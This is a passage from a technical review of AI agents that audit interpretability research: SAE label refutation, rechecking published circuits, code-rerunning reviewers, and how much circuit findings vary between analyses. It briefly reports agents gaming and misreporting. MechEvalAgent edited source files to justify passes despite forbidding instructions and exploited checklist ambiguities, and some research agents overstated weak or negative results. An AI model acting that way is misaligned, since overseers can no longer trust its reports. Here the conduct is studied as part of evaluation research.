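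A random sample of 400 latents would be enough to estimate the failure rate of a whole dictionary's labels to within about five percentage points, and testing it would cost $156 to $680 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices. Testing every label makes more sense when people intend to rely on individual labels, for example in a safety monitor.

### When an agent can reject the label

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a task much closer to pure refutation. Earlier researchers had labelled some latents "reasoning features" because they were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether these latents tracked reasoning or only the words that tend to come with it, such as "wait" and "let".

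For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most strongly into the ordinary text, sometimes with a little context. These insertions alone activated between 45% and 90% of the latents.

Gemini 3 Pro then tried to break the label on a sample of the remaining latents:

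1. It looked at text that activated the latent and proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting.
2. It wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. This counted as a false positive if the latent reached more than half its highest activation on the original reasoning passages.
3. It paraphrased reasoning passages to keep the reasoning but remove the pattern. This counted as a false negative if activation fell below 5% of that highest value.
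4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 latents tested this way kept its label as a reasoning feature, and the model rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to formal phrases like "We are given". By the paper's figures, this stage took about 28 hours on one A100 GPU for all 248, or $56 at $2 an hour, plus Gemini fees.

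These refutations have an advantage over label scores because each comes with examples that other researchers can run. They can check that the latent responds strongly to a passage without trusting the agent's summary, but they still have to agree that the passage contains no reasoning, which is harder for some passages than others.

None of the 248 latents passed, but ten rounds of deliberate attack might break almost any label, including a good one. Running the same procedure on latents with uncontroversial labels, perhaps for a language or a programming keyword, would show how often it rejects labels that are roughly true. That rate matters more than usual here because Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict.

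Ma and colleagues do offer a reason to expect the result. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread over many other directions and different in every passage. In their idealized case, the dictionary contains all of these directions, at right angles to one another. A sparsity penalty λ then shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

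Suppose the cue has strength 1, and the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength but is spread over 100 directions, so each coordinate is typically about 0.1. With λ = 0.6, the cutoff is 0.3, which reduces the cue to 0.7 and sets nearly all the other coordinates to zero. Even with perfect directions, the dictionary loses most of the reasoning and keeps mainly the word that accompanies it.

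The calculation is simplified, and real dictionaries are not perfect in the way it assumes. But if it is roughly right, single latents would be poor units for any behavior that takes a different form each time, as the rule for knight moves might in a chess program, and better labels would not fix this. The experiments don't establish this. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread across many latents, or stored in a form that no single latent captures, and they tested only candidates chosen for their activity on reasoning text.

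### When an agent must submit a latent

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan et al., September 2026) sets the reverse task, in which the agent starts with a concept and looks for a matching latent. Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, from Latin to weather forecasts. The agent can test up to 64 passages at a time and must then submit one latent.

The overall score is the average of three others. Besides the scores for steering and for separating the concept from other text, there is a rank score. It is based on the latent's average position, r, when all latents are sorted by their activation on text about the concept:

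Rank = 100 × 2·r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

Kimi K3 had the best overall score among the agents, 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. The gap was widest in steering, where the best agent was Grok 4.6.

Those gaps probably overstate the difference in skill. The expert latents get 100 for rank by definition, and the experts had checked their choices on the evaluation texts, which the agents could not see. The search tool measured only activation, so the agents could not test steering before submitting. On real estate listings, two latents chosen by agents scored 90 and 94 for steering, against 39 for the experts' choice, although the model's output broke down in 33% and 53% of cases.

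Some of the agents' refutations were very good. Claude Opus 5 found a latent with an activation of 32.9 on a sentence about a sleeping cat. It then tested the latent on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.0 and 24.5. The latent was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it and chose the experts' latent, which barely responded to either phrase.

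On another task, the same model designed a good test but ignored the result. It was looking for a feature that responds to Portuguese, and it wrote the same passage in three languages. Its candidate scored 3.8 on the Portuguese version, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English, and the model submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature that responds to clinical symptoms. Its candidate scored 70 on a patient history that contained no symptoms, and the agent dismissed that score as negligible in its report.

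More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 passages per task and tested 32 candidates. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 passages, tested 67 candidates and came sixth.

The Portuguese task also exposed a problem with the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the experts' latent, which is the benchmark's reference answer, on an English passage about the Portuguese language. The latent scored 33.7, higher than on either of two Portuguese passages in the same test (21.0 and 26.8). Claude Opus 4.8 found that it scored 45.6 on a French passage about Brazil and only 10.0 on a Portuguese one. By the standards of negative testing, both agents had found good evidence against the latent's label, "Portuguese text".

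Both submitted other latents, which did not respond to those English and French passages. Sol's latent separated the evaluation texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' latent. But it was only weakly active, with an average position of 643 compared with 13 for the experts' latent. Its rank score was therefore 100 × 26/656, or about 4. Sol scored 64 on the task overall and Opus 4.8 scored 69. Kimi K3 submitted the experts' latent and scored 95.

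Tan and colleagues' reason for this rule is that a weakly active latent, however selective, may be only a minor part of how the model represents Portuguese. That is a fair point against Sol's latent, but it doesn't make the experts' latent fit the label better. The benchmark gave no credit for discovering that the reference answer was flawed.

The rules also require every agent to submit a latent, so no agent can report the stronger negative result that the dictionary has no good latent for the concept. Such a result was unlikely anyway, because every task was built around a latent that experts had already found.

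Researchers could add tasks where "none" is the right answer by removing the reference latent and its close substitutes from the search. They would have to decide which latents count as substitutes. In the Portuguese task, for example, removing only the experts' choice would leave Sol's latent, which steers the model into Portuguese at least as well.

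## Agents that recheck published circuit findings

Published circuits give agents plenty to refute, because each one comes with specific claims about what particular parts of a model do, usually attention heads and MLPs rather than dictionary latents. A claim can fail because the code doesn't do what the paper reports, or because the component is mislabeled, as when a head that supposedly copies names does something else. Both are errors within an ontology, since researchers can correct them and keep the same units. If heads and MLPs are the wrong parts to describe, that is an error of the ontology, and correcting every label won't fix it. The amplification worry is mainly about errors of the ontology, so it matters which kind the agents find.

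### A second look at six circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Two of the circuits, one in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-160M, identify who receives the drink in the Mary-and-John example. The other four compare years, form acronyms, recall the color of an object and keep track of which box holds what. The circuits range from 8 to 64 components.

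The agent received 20 example prompts and worked on one component at a time. It could look up which earlier tokens a head attends to. It could also use the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the words that the output would favor as the next token. A third tool, activation patching, let it overwrite a component's output with one from a different prompt. Each iteration had three steps:

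1. The agent read the results of its previous experiments.
2. It wrote three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chose the next experiments and gave a reason for each, often writing new prompts for them.

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 (layer 9, head 9) attended strongly to the person who wasn't giving. The agent tested whether the sentence had to involve giving by trying sentences like "Sarah talked to". It tested whether the sentence had to involve people by trying a company that sends a proposal to a client. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and doesn't work for companies.

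The agent averaged 4.5 iterations and about 14 tool calls per component. It made 6,382 calls over three runs of every circuit. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each description matched best.

Haklay and colleagues compared this agent with a one-shot system, in which the same model had to explain the component from a fixed set of results, without running any experiments of its own. The one-shot system matched the published explanations about as well as the agent did. This weakens the argument about cheap labor, since the agent designed and ran thousands of experiments and came no closer to the experts' explanations.

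The measure may be partly to blame. The judge only had to pick the closest entry from a short list of published explanations. The list for the year-comparing circuit has just two entries, so picking at random would be right half the time. An agent that found that head 9.9 fails on companies would get no more credit than one that had never checked.

### A previous-token head that often looks elsewhere

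The agent's disagreements with the experts were more useful than its score. The most important was over head 2.6 in Pythia-160M. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had labeled it a previous-token head, the type that performs the first step in the "Harry Potter" example. In the agent's experiments, the head did not consistently attend to the previous token.

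Under the scoring rule, any departure from the published label would count against the agent. Haklay and colleagues instead checked the label by running the model on 150 texts from the Pile, a large dataset for training language models, and recording where the head attended. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The head favored the previous token 42% of the time, so the label's prediction failed more often than it succeeded. Even so, 42% is a strong tendency, because a head that attended at random in a text of 50 tokens would favor the previous token about 2% of the time. The label also came from one narrow task, and the head might behave more regularly there than on ordinary text. But the agent had started from prompts for that task, which weakens this defense of the label.

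Such a label could arise partly from the original method's low threshold. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as belonging to a type if it scored above 10% on a test for that type's behavior and if removing it hurt the model's performance, so heads that show the behavior only some of the time could qualify.

They also found that heads change functions during training. Head 4.6 of the same model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such functions, and the model's performance stayed stable. A head's label may therefore be accurate for only part of training.

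A second disagreement concerned the box-tracking circuit, where researchers had labeled 40 heads "value fetchers", which supposedly attend to the object in the requested box and copy it. Both the agent and the one-shot system described several of these heads differently, so Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half the examples, and one head did so in just 2%. For five of the heads, the logit lens favored a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time. The label could still be right about the group, since 40 unreliable heads can together produce a reliable answer, but it describes many of the individual heads poorly. Four members of the team had co-written the paper that introduced the label, so they were reporting a problem with their own work.

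In both cases the agent found the reason for suspicion, and people designed the test that settled the matter. The test for head 2.6 was so simple that an agent could easily have run it. But the team had asked the agent to explain the head, not to challenge an existing label, and had not shown it the label.

### Memory and guesswork

An agent's agreement with a published circuit means little if the underlying model was trained on the paper. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without giving it any tools, about the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Its answer listed heads by layer and number and put at least 16 of the 18 in the right groups. GPT-5, which served as the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit.

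The agent's transcripts would not have revealed that Claude could largely recite the published circuit. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. Oddly, it still missed some of the published labels.

Claude could also guess well. It said it did not recognize the box-tracking circuit, but when asked how such a circuit might work, it often gave an outline much like the published one. Guessing is easier because only a few circuits of this kind are well known and they tend to involve similar steps.

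To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team blended each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The accuracy of both systems fell substantially once α passed 0.7. If Claude were simply reciting the paper, its accuracy should hardly depend on α, so the experimental results did matter. Below 0.7, accuracy barely changed, and Haklay and colleagues can't say whether the systems relied on memory or worked out the right answer despite the noise.

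Recovering the real result from the blended one would be quite feasible if the team shuffled each result separately. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the right name. With α = 0.6, the blended result still shows 32% on that name and 48% on a random token. A single prompt would be misleading, but over ten prompts the right name would keep reappearing while the random token changed.

An agent that has memorized the published answer will lean toward it, so its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Its disagreement is stronger evidence of a problem, because the agent reached it despite that bias.

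### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behavior largely unchanged. One set of a head's weights determines where it attends, and another determines what information it passes on. The team exchanged each set separately and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed over 40 examples. The distance between two heads is the average of the two changes:

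distance = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they pass on)

The team then checked whether heads with the same label are close together. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the head is closer to its own group. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads.

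| Source of the grouping | Lowest average over five circuits | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| One-shot system | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Agent | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Published | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The published groups beat random groups on all five circuits, which is good evidence that the labels capture something real. But the scores are low. The colored-objects circuit scored 0.02, which means its heads are barely closer to their own group than to the next closest group.

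The labels may not be why an exchange fails, because heads in different layers receive input at different stages of processing, and two that do the same job could still fail when exchanged. Two heads with different jobs could also pass, because heads that hardly affect the output will look alike whatever they do. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

It also couldn't have caught the problem with head 2.6, because that head is the only member of its published group and there is no other head to swap it with.

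### Rerunning the code

Agents can also check whether the reported experiment happened. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which reviews interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 research outputs. Research agents had produced ten replications of known findings and ten studies of open questions, and the other ten outputs were code repositories for papers by human researchers.

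MechEvalAgent reads the plan, the code and the report, reruns the code, and completes a checklist of pass-or-fail items. The items include whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code computes what the report describes. To test replication, an agent repeats the experiment in a new session without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two sets of results.

Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages, mismatched array shapes and results without error bars. Others affected the findings directly:

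- A research agent replicating the GPT-2 circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. The circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
- An agent studying acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, which became 0.72 in the replication. It had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning this.
- In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components.
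- A human-written repository had no code for some of the probing and attack experiments in its paper.

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about a project still under way, described a research agent whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given. Other agents reported experiments that switched components off, but their code contained no such step. Like the broken sprint in Chanin's autoencoder project, these tests could not have refuted anything.

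Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same outputs with the same checklist, and each output had only one reviewer. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had not reported.

Some of the 51 issues are clearly real, including the undisclosed use of 20 examples, but others are matters of taste. On the item about redundant code, MechEvalAgent matched the reviewers' judgments only 30 to 40% of the time, mainly because it flagged copied blocks of code that the reviewers accepted. That is about 20 disagreements across 30 outputs, which could make up more than a third of the 51 if the totals include them.

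The reviewers gave MechEvalAgent's assessments over 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own team's system. They also caught 20 failures that it missed. In one, a report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a whole set of tasks, but the number came from the translation task alone.

Bai and colleagues emphasize that MechEvalAgent agreed with the reviewers on over 80% of checklist items, but a better measure of its value is that it found 77% of the failures the reviewers found. The checklist has 22 standard items for agent-made outputs and 18 for human ones, which makes about 620 verdicts in total. If the 87 failures are verdicts of this kind, the reviewers passed about 86% of the items, and a program that passed everything would have matched them on all of those without finding a single problem.

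Agreement fell to about 45% on average when MechEvalAgent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Bai and colleagues found that these restricted versions failed too many items, especially those that required running something. This supports their case for running the code, because a reviewer that fails whatever it can't check is little use for finding real refutations.

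The full system tended to err in the other direction. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts and file restrictions mostly stopped the edits, but the team noticed that the agent still tended to avoid negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass.

The test of generalization is lenient by design. A finding passes if it holds for at least one example on a new model, and MechEvalAgent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. All 20 agent-made outputs passed. Because the test doesn't look for cases where a finding fails, these passes are weak evidence of how widely the findings hold.

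The reviewers needed 2.2 hours per output on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for agent-made outputs and about an hour for human-made ones. Tan argued that the bottleneck in automated interpretability had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them, and admitted that the team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

### Circuits with a known program

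Evaluating agents is easier when somebody knows the right answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used small transformers compiled from short programs. Earlier researchers had retrained these models so that their weights looked more natural while every step of the program stayed in a known component. Khan and colleagues labeled 163 components in 84 such circuits. They left out two circuits for the Mary-and-John task because agents might remember it.

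One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer flags each x, and a head in the second layer averages the flags up to the current position.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in total. It then assigns the component one of five roles, describes what the component does, and infers the task of the whole circuit. Two AI judges score each description 0 if wrong, 0.5 if partly right and 1 if right, and the lower score counts.

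| Model running HyVE | Correct role | Description score | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are the least impressive. Three of the roles apply only to MLPs and two only to heads, so someone who gave every MLP and every head the most common role for its type would be right 64% of the time without running an experiment. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model averaged only 0.59.

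In the fraction program, HyVE correctly reported that the second-layer head computes a running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends mainly to the x tokens. It attends equally to every position so far. A head that favored the x's would overestimate the fraction, and one that attended only to x's would always return 1, so a well-chosen test could have refuted the claim about attention. But one of the plans for testing this head was just to switch it off and see whether the output got worse, which it would under either account.

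Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the soundest, at 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans scored only 1.24, though its code almost always ran. Leaving out the testing stage lowered task accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Yet it identified the task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. As with the one-shot system, testing an answer did little to raise a score based on final answers.

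HyVE did refute one hypothesis very well on a naturally trained model. The team gave it ten components that seem to be involved when Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, including some that look important but have little effect. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE first proposed that head 16.1 was a main carrier of the third number. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, so HyVE rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed head 16.1 together with two other heads, and accuracy fell significantly more than when only the other two were removed.

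Human raters judged 8 of Claude's 10 descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it often mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. This result comes from a single circuit, but it suggests that success on small known programs may not carry over to real models.

### Whether the agents questioned the components

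Sorted by type, the errors found across these projects look like this:

| Type of error | Examples | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution or reporting | Missing code, an undisclosed subset of examples, a "supported" circuit at −4.2% | MechEvalAgent and human reviewers |
| Wrong or incomplete label | Head 2.6, many of the value fetchers | Agents disagreed with the label, then people tested it |
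| Wrong units | None | |

No agent questioned the division into heads and MLPs, but none had much opportunity to. Haklay and colleagues supplied the components and assumed they were correct. Their instructions required a single hypothesis for each component that covered most of the prompts, and then required Claude to put every component in a group, so an agent could not easily report that a head had no single function.

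Khan and colleagues likewise told HyVE that the components were relevant and had it choose exactly one role for each. The components in their benchmark are correct by construction, so an agent would have been wrong to reject them. MechEvalAgent's checklist covers whether tests confirm each component's function, but not whether the component is a sensible one. The empty row in the table is therefore weak evidence about what agents could find if asked to look.

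Some of the label errors might turn out to be errors in the choice of unit to label. Head 2.6's job could be narrower than its label, such as attending to the previous token only inside names, and a better label would fix that. But the head could also do several unrelated jobs, as researchers thought the cat-and-car neuron did, or share one job with other heads. In those cases, a single head may be the wrong thing to label.

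Agents could investigate this with existing tools. They could sort the 150 texts by whether the head attended to the previous token, then look for a rule that predicts which group a new text belongs to. If no simple rule worked, they could decompose the attention weights, ignoring the boundaries between heads, and check whether the previous-token behavior appeared as a single component spread across several heads.

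Tigges and colleagues found that jobs move between attention heads during training, which gives some reason to have agents recheck published circuits. Tigges and colleagues take the finding as good news for circuits, because the overall algorithm stays the same. That is fair if the algorithm is what matters, but the finding also suggests that the job may be a more natural unit than the head that performs it.

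Before trusting agents with this question, researchers could test them on known programs deliberately divided in the wrong places. They could present two components as one, or split one component's output into two arbitrary parts, and see whether an agent reports that the parts make no sense. HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the commercial models, so testing all 84 circuits this way would cost about $150 at most. If agents missed wrong divisions even in known programs, their failure to object to a real model's units would be very weak evidence that those units are right. The task would be harder in real models, where even the list of components in a circuit can depend on the method researchers use to find the circuit.

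## Fifteen thousand analyses of one circuit, and the missing ground truth

Researchers looking for a circuit must first choose software, settings and a standard of success. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much those choices affect the result, using GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit could supply part of that account, but Mahale reasoned that such an account is worth little if a second competent analyst with the same model and software would produce an incompatible one.

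Mahale, the paper's only author, reports no use of research agents. But agents could easily do this kind of work, since it consists of repeating one analysis thousands of times with different settings.

### Seven choices

The software scores each connection between a model's components by how much the output should change if the connection is cut, and then keeps the highest-scoring ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

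- how the software scores connections (seven options)
- what replaces the signal on a cut connection, such as zero or an average (seven)
- how to write the altered prompts that supply some of those replacement signals (four, relevant to only five of the seven replacements)
- which metric to use when judging the circuit (four)
- what threshold to set on that metric, which determines the circuit's size (three)
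- how to word the prompts (two)
- which random seed to use when sampling the prompts (five)

These make 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. Mahale publicly committed to the analysis plan before running them.

In 8,279 analyses, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a short program turned the circuit into a statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale used fixed code for this because a language model would have added its own variation.

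The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two analyses picked at random support different statements. If n_c of the N analyses support statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 among three statements. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, of which 6 × 5 = 30 agree on the first statement, 3 × 2 = 6 agree on the second and none agree on the third. The other 54 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 54/90 = 0.60.

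| What the analyses have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Replacement for cut signals | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Only 41% of the analyses supported the most common statement, which places the behavior in a large circuit, mostly in early layers. The second most common, with 28%, places it in a small circuit in late layers. Both fall short of 80%, the loosest standard Mahale considered for a legal filing.

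### How much of the disagreement is about size

Much of this contradiction comes from comparing tiny circuits with very large ones. A third of the circuits had 10 connections, and 27% had 10,000, nearly a third of all the connections in the model. Mahale's breakdown by size implies that circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced 87% of the "early layers, distributed" statements. Even 1,000 connections chosen at random touch every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, so describing where a circuit that large lies conveys little.

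Differences in size also explain most of the low overlap between circuits. The median pair shares only 4% of the connections that appear in either circuit. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can share at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, which alone limits their overlap to at most 4%.

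Comparing circuits of the same size is fairer, and Mahale reports that comparison prominently. The resulting disagreement rate of 27% still exceeds the 20% limit set in advance. It also understates the disagreement among small circuits, because every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. Leaving out those two sizes raises the rate to about 45%.

Random circuits of the same size disagree more often, in 42% of pairs compared with 27% for the real circuits, so the software is finding something about the model. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the random circuits looked more stable than the real ones (68% against 73%), because large random circuits all give the same statement. An agent that reported only the pooled comparison would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

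The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The exact percentages also depend on which analyses were kept. Nearly every circuit passed under one of the four metrics, while most failed under each of the other three, so that one metric accounts for 52% of the final set instead of the planned 25%.

Another fifteen thousand analyses from the same grid would only narrow the error bars on the flip rate, which are already less than one percentage point either way. They would not help an analyst choose between the early and late layers.

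Some of the disagreement arises because analysts are asking different questions. Méloux and colleagues argue that a request for an explanation has a definite answer only after researchers have said which experiments the explanation must predict, what form it may take and how they will score its errors. Two analysts who use different metrics may therefore both be right. The harder case is when everyone asks the same question and several incompatible answers fit equally well.

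### When several explanations pass every test

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value fits the available evidence. Likewise, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only candidate that fits the evidence, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore.

Méloux and colleagues had earlier tested whether explanations meet this standard, using networks small enough to check every candidate. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The team searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for a circuit and then worked out what algorithm it carries out. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network whose activity matches its steps.

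Both strategies gave many valid answers. Several circuits reproduced the network's output without error, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. Even networks with random weights had many valid explanations.

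A tiny example from Méloux and colleagues shows how this can happen. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

The usual way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check the output. A circuit containing only A, only B or both would pass, because either one alone is enough to give Y = X. An analyst could therefore report that A, B or both produce the output, and each answer would get a perfect score.

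Repeating the test doesn't help, because both explanations predict every result equally well. Each trial multiplies the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Here that ratio is exactly 1, so even a million automated trials would leave the odds unchanged. Automation would help if the predictions differed even slightly, since a thousand trials that each favored one explanation by a factor of just 1.01 would multiply the odds by about 21,000.

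Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since A alone and B alone are equally simple. With n copies of the input instead of two, 2ⁿ − 1 circuits pass the test (1,023 for ten copies), and n of them tie for smallest. Real models contain backups of this kind. When researchers switch off an important attention head, other heads often compensate for some of the lost effect.

Features have a similar problem. *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* points out that a reversible transformation can make a network's activations unintelligible without changing what the network does. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Someone could replace x with Mx, for any invertible matrix M, and W with WM⁻¹. The result is unchanged, because

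(WM⁻¹)(Mx) = Wx

The individual numbers in Mx may look nothing like those in x. Choosing between the two representations requires a further assumption, for example that features are sparse or that they line up with neurons, and these assumptions are in dispute.

### A different kind of experiment

In the example with A and B, one new kind of experiment rules out every explanation except the circuit with both nodes. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that uses only A in the same way. Méloux and colleagues prove that when some explanation fits perfectly, adding new kinds of experiment can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

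The researchers knew which experiment to run because they had designed the network. In a large model, a backup may operate only in some contexts, and the researchers describe finding the right set of interventions as an open problem.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turn this into a general rule about cost. Suppose a researcher wants to certify a claim about how a network works, with an error rate of at most α. Let D* be the average evidence per trial, under the best mix of experiments, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to certify the claim needs at least

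ln(1/α) / D*

trials on average. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300.

Their clearest case is a pair of tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give identical outputs at a chosen delay. Inputs and outputs at that delay can't show which is which. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

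He and colleagues also studied language models, including GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the same model and task that Mahale used. To find how many attention heads carry the answer, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt that has a different right answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer. In GPT-2 small, some set of three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and no single head or pair does. So a precise enough question can have a definite answer even in the model where Mahale's analysts would disagree.

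They then audited seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they recorded a claim, such as "at most two heads suffice", and predicted how many interventions the test would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

Two of their results matter for automated research. The usual method is to measure a circuit's success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and accept the claim if the rate is high enough. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their procedure accepted none in 3,600 audits of such claims. It also stays valid however the candidate circuits were found, as long as it counts only evidence collected after a candidate is proposed. Thousands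 of agents could therefore propose candidates without the increase in false positives that usually comes from testing so many.

But these certificates don't help researchers choose between rival circuits or units. "At most one component suffices" would be true of the network with A and B, and either node would prove it. Showing that no smaller set works is possible but takes more interventions. Ruling out each head on its own took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Even then, the result applies only to heads. Another researcher might certify that five dictionary latents suffice for the same task, and both claims could be true.

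### Many circuits, one mechanism

Another reply is that circuits can look different while doing the same thing. If so, Mahale's flip rate may mostly reflect which of many equivalent circuits the software happened to return.

The best evidence for this comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model should continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and ran the circuit-finding software three times for each model and word set, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared about 37% of their connections on average, compared with about 39% for two circuits from the same band.

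The team then tested whether the differences mattered:

- Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.
- When the researchers moved part of a model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the answer followed at least 94% of the time in those same four models.

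To check that the procedure doesn't always find a single mechanism, they also trained small transformers on a task with two mechanisms. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorized table. In six of the models, switching off components gave direct confirmation that the two rules depended on different ones. The same procedure then found clearly different circuits, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

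This is strong evidence for the copying task, but the size of the effect depends on how the researchers cut connections. When they substituted average signals, the benefit to other bands in the largest model fell from 97% to 66% of the benefit to the original band. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results overall.

Mahale had anticipated the objection. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits did agree on 60% of prompts about whether the answer came out right, but circuits can agree by chance if each is right most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

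κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

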